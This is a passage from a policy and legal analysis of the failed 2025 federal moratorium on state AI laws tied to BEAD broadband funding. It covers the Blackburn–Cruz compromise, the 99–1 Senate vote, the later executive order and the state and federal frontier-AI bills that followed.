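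Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made Cruz's case harder to defend when he posted the same day that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws." An optional program could do that only if every state joined. The post would not have changed what the bill meant, but Lutnick's department would have administered the program.

### What the June 27 rewrite fixed

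MacDonough reopened her review and met Cruz and Cantwell on the night of June 25. The next day Cantwell told reporters that the parliamentarian wanted a rewrite, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. Cruz's office would not discuss the talks and accused Democrats of trying to "wishcast in public." Some Republicans were confused too. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said he needed to know whether the provision concerned $500 million or $40 billion, since "the difference is significant," according to Politico's *Senate GOP dealt major blow on megabill health care plans*.

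On June 27, Senate Democrats announced the parliamentarian's revised advice. The provision could stay in the bill if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*. Republicans released new text the same day.

The Center for American Progress said the new text addressed "nearly every issue" it had raised about the older BEAD money. But Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* on June 30 that all $42.45 billion was still at risk.

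The June 29 amendment that Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, has the narrower wording. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that the amendment had the same rule on deobligation as the text it would have replaced.

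| | June 5 | June 25 | June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that (q) bound | All | Those with any BEAD money obligated after enactment | Those with a share of the new $500 million |
| Money that (p) withheld | Any BEAD money not yet obligated | Any BEAD money obligated after enactment, arguably including payments to subgrantees | The new $500 million |
| Money that (g) let Commerce take back | Any of the state's BEAD grant | Any of the state's BEAD grant | Any of the state's BEAD grant, if it had taken new money |
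| States that had to certify compliance | All BEAD recipients | All BEAD recipients | Those with a share of the new $500 million |

The Center for American Progress was largely right about states that declined the new money. They no longer had to certify anything, and the ban would not have applied to old money that Commerce took back and obligated again. But Arnold and Bullock were right about states that accepted, because (g) still covered "grant funds awarded," with no limit to the new funds. Utah could still have lost its $317 million if it accepted. Cruz's office acknowledged that states could lose BEAD funding if they took the extra money, which is hard to reconcile with MacDonough's advice that the conditions could apply only to the new $500 million.

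Cantwell also objected that Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless it included a share of the new money. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong." But the text appropriated the $500 million "to carry out the Program" without setting up a separate application for states that wanted the money or expressly protecting states that refused it.

### Lawsuits by companies

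Bullock and Arnold thought that private companies could probably have enforced the ban as well. Subsection (q) barred states from enforcing certain laws, without mentioning Commerce or making the loss of funds the only penalty. The Airline Deregulation Act has similar wording, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court let airlines use that law to block state enforcement. As with the House version, an AI company could have sued first or raised the ban as a defense.

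This would have made the bargain much riskier for a state. Even if Commerce chose to overlook a violation, any company the state tried to regulate could have gone to court. It was also unclear whether a state could have escaped the ban by returning the money.

Arnold and Bullock argued that private enforcement created a separate Byrd rule problem. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but letting outside companies sue is not part of the agreement between Commerce and the state. They proposed a clause limiting the remedy to loss of the new money. The June 29 text had no such clause, and MacDonough appears not to have ruled on the question.

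States would have had a good counterargument that (q) was only a term of a grant. On June 26, 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* that patients could not sue South Carolina over one of the conditions attached to Medicaid money. The Court noted that when a state breaks a funding condition, the usual remedy is for the federal government to cut off the funds. *Medina* would have helped the states' argument, but it concerned suits under a civil rights statute, so it would not have settled whether companies could use (q) to block state laws.

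### Whether the condition was coercive

More than two dozen House Democrats called tying the moratorium to broadband money "coercive," according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Dems Don’t Want BEAD Money Conditioned on AI Moratorium* (2025). They meant it as political criticism, but the Supreme Court also has a legal test for coercion.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. It said that funding conditions must serve the general welfare, be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the federal program and not violate other parts of the Constitution. The Court added that a financial inducement could be strong enough to amount to compulsion.

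In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found a funding condition unconstitutionally coercive. The Affordable Care Act threatened states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money if they refused to expand the program. That money made up more than 10% of an average state's budget, whereas South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). The Court let Congress withhold the new Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the program, but not their existing money.

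A condition on only the new $500 million would very likely have been constitutional. Utah could have refused $3.5 million without much hardship, and a rule about AI had some relation to BEAD because the bill would have let the program fund AI infrastructure.

A condition on all of a state's BEAD money would have been easier to challenge. As in *NFIB*, Congress would have been using money that states already counted on to impose a new policy. But BEAD is a one-time construction program far smaller than Medicaid, so a court might not have found the pressure overwhelming. States probably had better arguments under *Dole*'s other tests. They had joined BEAD when it had no condition about AI laws, and in June 2025 even senators could not agree on what the new condition covered. Suspending a law on AI in hiring also has little apparent connection to laying cable in rural areas. These arguments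 would have been weaker for a state that took the new money knowing that (g) put its old grant at risk.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump revived the link between broadband money and state AI laws in an executive order he signed on December 11, 2025. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, the order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome." It also directed the Commerce Department to list problematic state rules and threatened to restrict BEAD and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

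The BEAD threat concerned "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states pay for broadband connections. Fierce Network's *New Senate bill wants to secure BEAD non-deployment funds* reported that the order tied this money to "onerous" state AI laws. Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* put these funds at an estimated $21 billion, about 42 times the new money in Cruz's provision.

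The order had a weaker legal basis than the June drafts. Under *Dole*, Congress must state a funding condition clearly, and the 2021 law that created BEAD has no condition about AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a condition from the 2025 bill. Commerce could argue that its general authority over the program was enough to impose one, but a state could reply that Congress had declined to give it this power.

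Two Republican senators, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, responded within a week. Their bill, *S. 3565* (2025), would let states use the leftover money for purposes such as workforce development and making networks more resilient.

By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no indication that it had withheld money or sued a state under the order, the Associated Press found. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Illinois legislators had passed a safety bill for frontier models almost unanimously. Its sponsor dismissed the threat, saying "we're pretty independent." The governor signed the bill in July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

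It was still unclear in 2026 what would happen to the leftover broadband money, and members of Congress were writing to Commerce to ask. States had hoped to spend the money on things like telehealth and cybersecurity. Delay can pressure a state even if Commerce never formally withholds a grant, and it gives the state no clear decision to challenge in court.

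## The Blackburn compromise, its collapse and the 99–1 vote

By late June 2025 the parliamentarian had cleared the moratorium, but Cruz still needed votes to keep it in the bill. Axios reported that if every Democrat voted to remove the provision, they would need only four of the Senate's 53 Republicans to join them. Blackburn had become the moratorium's leading Republican critic in the Senate, so Cruz spent the last weekend of the month negotiating with her.

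### What Blackburn wanted to protect

Tennessee enacted the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) in 2024 with strong support from Nashville's country music industry. The state already let people sue over unauthorized commercial use of their name or likeness. The act extended this protection to voices, including simulated ones, and made companies liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes it as the first state law to protect musicians from AI voice cloning.

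Blackburn also argued that the Senate text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. She had sponsored federal bills on these subjects, including the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which covers AI imitations of real people. Congress had passed neither. On June 18, before she made a deal with Cruz, she held a virtual roundtable on the moratorium with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington.

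### The June 29 amendment

The Congressional Record (2025) prints the Blackburn–Cruz deal as amendment 2602. It shortened the pause from ten years to five and kept the exemption for generally applicable laws, but now gave examples of them:

- laws on unfair or deceptive business practices
- laws on children's online safety and on child sexual abuse material
- rights of publicity, which let people control the commercial use of their identity
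- laws protecting a person's name, image, voice or likeness
- common law, such as negligence

The amendment also limited its exemptions to laws that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" in order to "reasonably effectuate" their broader purposes. This was a vaguer version of the House text's equal-treatment condition. The amendment did not define "undue" or "disproportionate," or set a baseline for courts to compare the burden on AI with.

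The House text joined its conditions for exemption with "and," so negligence law would have had to ease the use of AI to be exempt. The amendment avoided this problem. A law could qualify either by easing the use of AI or by meeting the conditions for generally applicable laws, provided that any fee it imposed was reasonable.

### The ELVIS Act under the burden test

If Tennessee had accepted the new broadband money and a singer had then sued the maker of a voice-cloning app under the ELVIS Act, the company could have argued that the moratorium blocked the suit. The singer would have pointed out that the amendment listed voice protection as an example of an exempt law. The company would have replied that the ELVIS Act puts a disproportionate burden on AI.

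Bullock and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law and AI on the night of June 29, thought the company had the better argument. They wrote that the ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, so AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects. They took the comma between the list and the burden condition as a strong sign that the condition covered every item, which would undercut an argument Tennessee might have made, that it applied only to the last item, common law. They added that common law is general and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a condition that applied only to common law would have had little purpose.

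The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* said instead that the new language "clarifies what was already true," because the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws. It accused some opponents of trying to scare people about loopholes. It predicted that the abuse would come from states, which would "contort" the exemption to regulate AI under another name.

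Bullock and Arnold were probably right about the comma but too confident about the result. The ELVIS Act's rule on unauthorized voices also applies to an advertiser who hires a human impersonator, so Tennessee could have defended it as even-handed. The rule on software is harder to defend, since it affects almost only AI companies. Tennessee's best argument would have been that Congress would not exempt voice protection by name and then take the exemption away in the same sentence. The company challenging the law could have answered that the list still protected older publicity laws that do not target software.

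The problem with R Street's reading is that it does not explain what the burden condition would have done if every generally applicable law was exempt anyway. Tennessee might have won in the end, but Blackburn had negotiated specifically to protect this law, and the amendment would have left the courts to decide whether it survived.

The same uncertainty affected children's safety. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* warned that the amendment could disrupt thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies. Dozens of state attorneys general, for example, were suing Meta over features allegedly designed to addict teenagers. An algorithm that chooses a teenager's videos is probably an automated decision system under the bill's definition, so Meta could have argued that the litigation put an undue burden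 on the algorithm.

Cantwell went further and said that states and parents would have to prove that state laws did not unduly burden AI. The amendment did not specify who had to prove this. It would have given companies a new defense rather than the complete shield Cantwell described, and only in states bound by the moratorium. But even a weak defense can delay a case for years. Bullock and Arnold also thought that facial recognition and data protection laws might lose an exemption that the earlier Senate text would have given them.

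### Opponents and supporters

Cruz needed Republican votes, but many Republican state officials opposed the moratorium. Opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the governors. The 17 were a majority of the country's Republican governors, Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

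Legislators in all 50 states opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped organize them, says 260 signed a joint letter, while MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* gives more than 260. The letter is good evidence that opposition was widespread, but it does not show what most of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators thought.

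Americans for Responsible Innovation also helped organize more than 130 advocacy groups. Child-safety groups were especially prominent, including Common Sense Media, which said Cruz and Blackburn had written the compromise without its input. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also lobbied Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity."

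Several opponents were on the right, including the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line House Republicans. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against the moratorium, and Hawley opposed it in the Senate. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the House bill in May but later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

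Supporters had more influence in Washington than in the states. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Google, OpenAI, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association also supported a moratorium. Cruz said Trump had called the deal with Blackburn "terrific."

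### The night of June 30

Opponents focused on the burden condition as soon as they saw the text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation as warning that "even the ELVIS Act" would remain subject to the moratorium. Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

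Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of June 30. She said its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." In her view, Congress should pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law before blocking state laws. She then joined Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in filing a new amendment to strike the provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

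The Senate was by then in a "vote-a-rama," the long series of quick amendment votes near the end of a reconciliation bill. Cruz began speaking about AI at 4:04 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's log (2025). He said the deal would have "passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, and he blamed "outside interests." He named China, California Governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that he said wanted to "mandate woke AI." Brown and O'Brien pointed out that he did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had opposed the moratorium.

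Blackburn's own explanation fits the events better. On the Senate floor she said there were "problems with the language" and that Congress had failed to pass laws on emerging technology while the states had acted. Tennessee's Republican attorney general had been campaigning against the moratorium alongside her, and critics had argued all day that her amendment failed to protect the Tennessee law it was written for.

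Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. He said many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. It began at 4:09 a.m. on July 1, and 15 minutes later the Senate had adopted her amendment 99–1. The official record lists it as vote 363 and dates it June 30 because the Senate had been in session since that day.

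Cruz voted for the amendment to strike his own provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

### What the 99 votes measure

The vote is poor evidence of how many senators opposed preemption. Blackburn's amendment struck the text already in the bill, which still had a ten-year pause, and the Senate never voted on the five-year version. By the roll call, Cruz had given up on the moratorium, so senators who favored it had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Opponents could also have used a no vote in attack ads about children and deepfakes. The next recorded vote that night, on wind and solar tax credits, split 47 to 53 along party lines.

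The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the result to a handful of Republicans, whose votes were decisive because Democrats were united and the Republican majority was small. Blackburn, Collins and Hawley were three of them. The Congressional Record also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor of Blackburn's amendment, which would make her a fourth, but it lists her as joining after the amendment was proposed, so she may have signed on after Cruz gave up.

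These numbers also cast doubt on Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily. If all 47 Democrats had opposed it, he could have lost only three Republicans, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Collins, Hawley and Murkowski would have brought him to that limit even with Blackburn's support. Still, the deal had a real chance. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that it had momentum before Blackburn withdrew. Jim Steyer, head of Common Sense Media and a moratorium opponent, said that hours before the vote it "looked like the moratorium might have survived."

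Republican leaders also had reason to drop the moratorium because Greene and the Freedom Caucus had made it a risk to a bill that mattered far more to the party. The whole bill passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 later that day, with Vance breaking the tie, and the House approved the Senate's version by 218 to 214 on July 3. Two more Republican defections in the House would have defeated it. Greene welcomed the Senate's vote to remove the moratorium.

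The 99–1 vote shows that almost no senator wanted to defend the moratorium on the record once it had lost. This is evidence that supporting it was politically risky, but many of the 99 senators who voted to remove it would probably have accepted it as part of the larger bill.

### State laws on frontier AI

Three states later passed laws regulating the developers of the most capable models: California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first to require annual independent audits, which start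 in 2028, as Morrison Foerster noted.

The House moratorium would almost certainly have stopped the states from enforcing these requirements. The laws single out AI and put duties on its developers, so they are not generally applicable, and the House text's exemption for criminal penalties would not have covered requirements backed by civil fines.

The Senate compromise would have had a less certain effect. Its exemptions would not have covered the three laws either, but the pause would have ended in mid-2030 and bound only states that took the new broadband money. California could have refused its share and enforced SB 53, unless the Commerce Department had found a way to force the money on it, as Cantwell feared. Legislators might also have been less willing to pass laws that a federal pause could make unenforceable. Kohler (2025), in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban*, expected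 the moratorium's defeat to embolden some states, though he thought competition for investment would keep restraining them.

### Later bills in Congress

Brett Guthrie, whose House committee had approved the original ban, promised after the vote to keep working for preemption. Kohler thought it could pass Congress through another reconciliation bill or a bipartisan compromise, which he thought unlikely.

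In September 2025 Cruz released an AI framework that aimed to prevent "burdensome" state regulation. He did not say what federal standard would replace the state laws, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*. The SANDBOX Act, a bill he released with the framework, would let companies apply for two-year waivers from certain federal regulations. At a hearing the same day, Blackburn again defended state laws, arguing that Congress had "proven incapable" of protecting creative work.

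That month House Republicans also introduced H.R. 5388, which combined a national AI policy with another temporary pause on state laws. Later in the year, House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. They dropped the attempt in early December, shortly before Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.

Blackburn released her own draft AI bill in 2026. It combined federal protections for children and creators with preemption of some state laws, which was consistent with her position in 2025.

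The bipartisan compromise that Kohler thought unlikely came closest to happening in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. After critics objected to the draft's preemption of state laws, the two and four other House members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

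A coalition opposed even that much preemption. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), it asked the Senate to make federal AI rules a minimum that states could exceed, and wrote that Congress should not trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards."

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three major frontier AI proposals before it, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

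| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organizations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and models must meet federal safety standards |

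Trahan's revised bill no longer had Obernolte as a formal sponsor, although she said they were still talking. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer.
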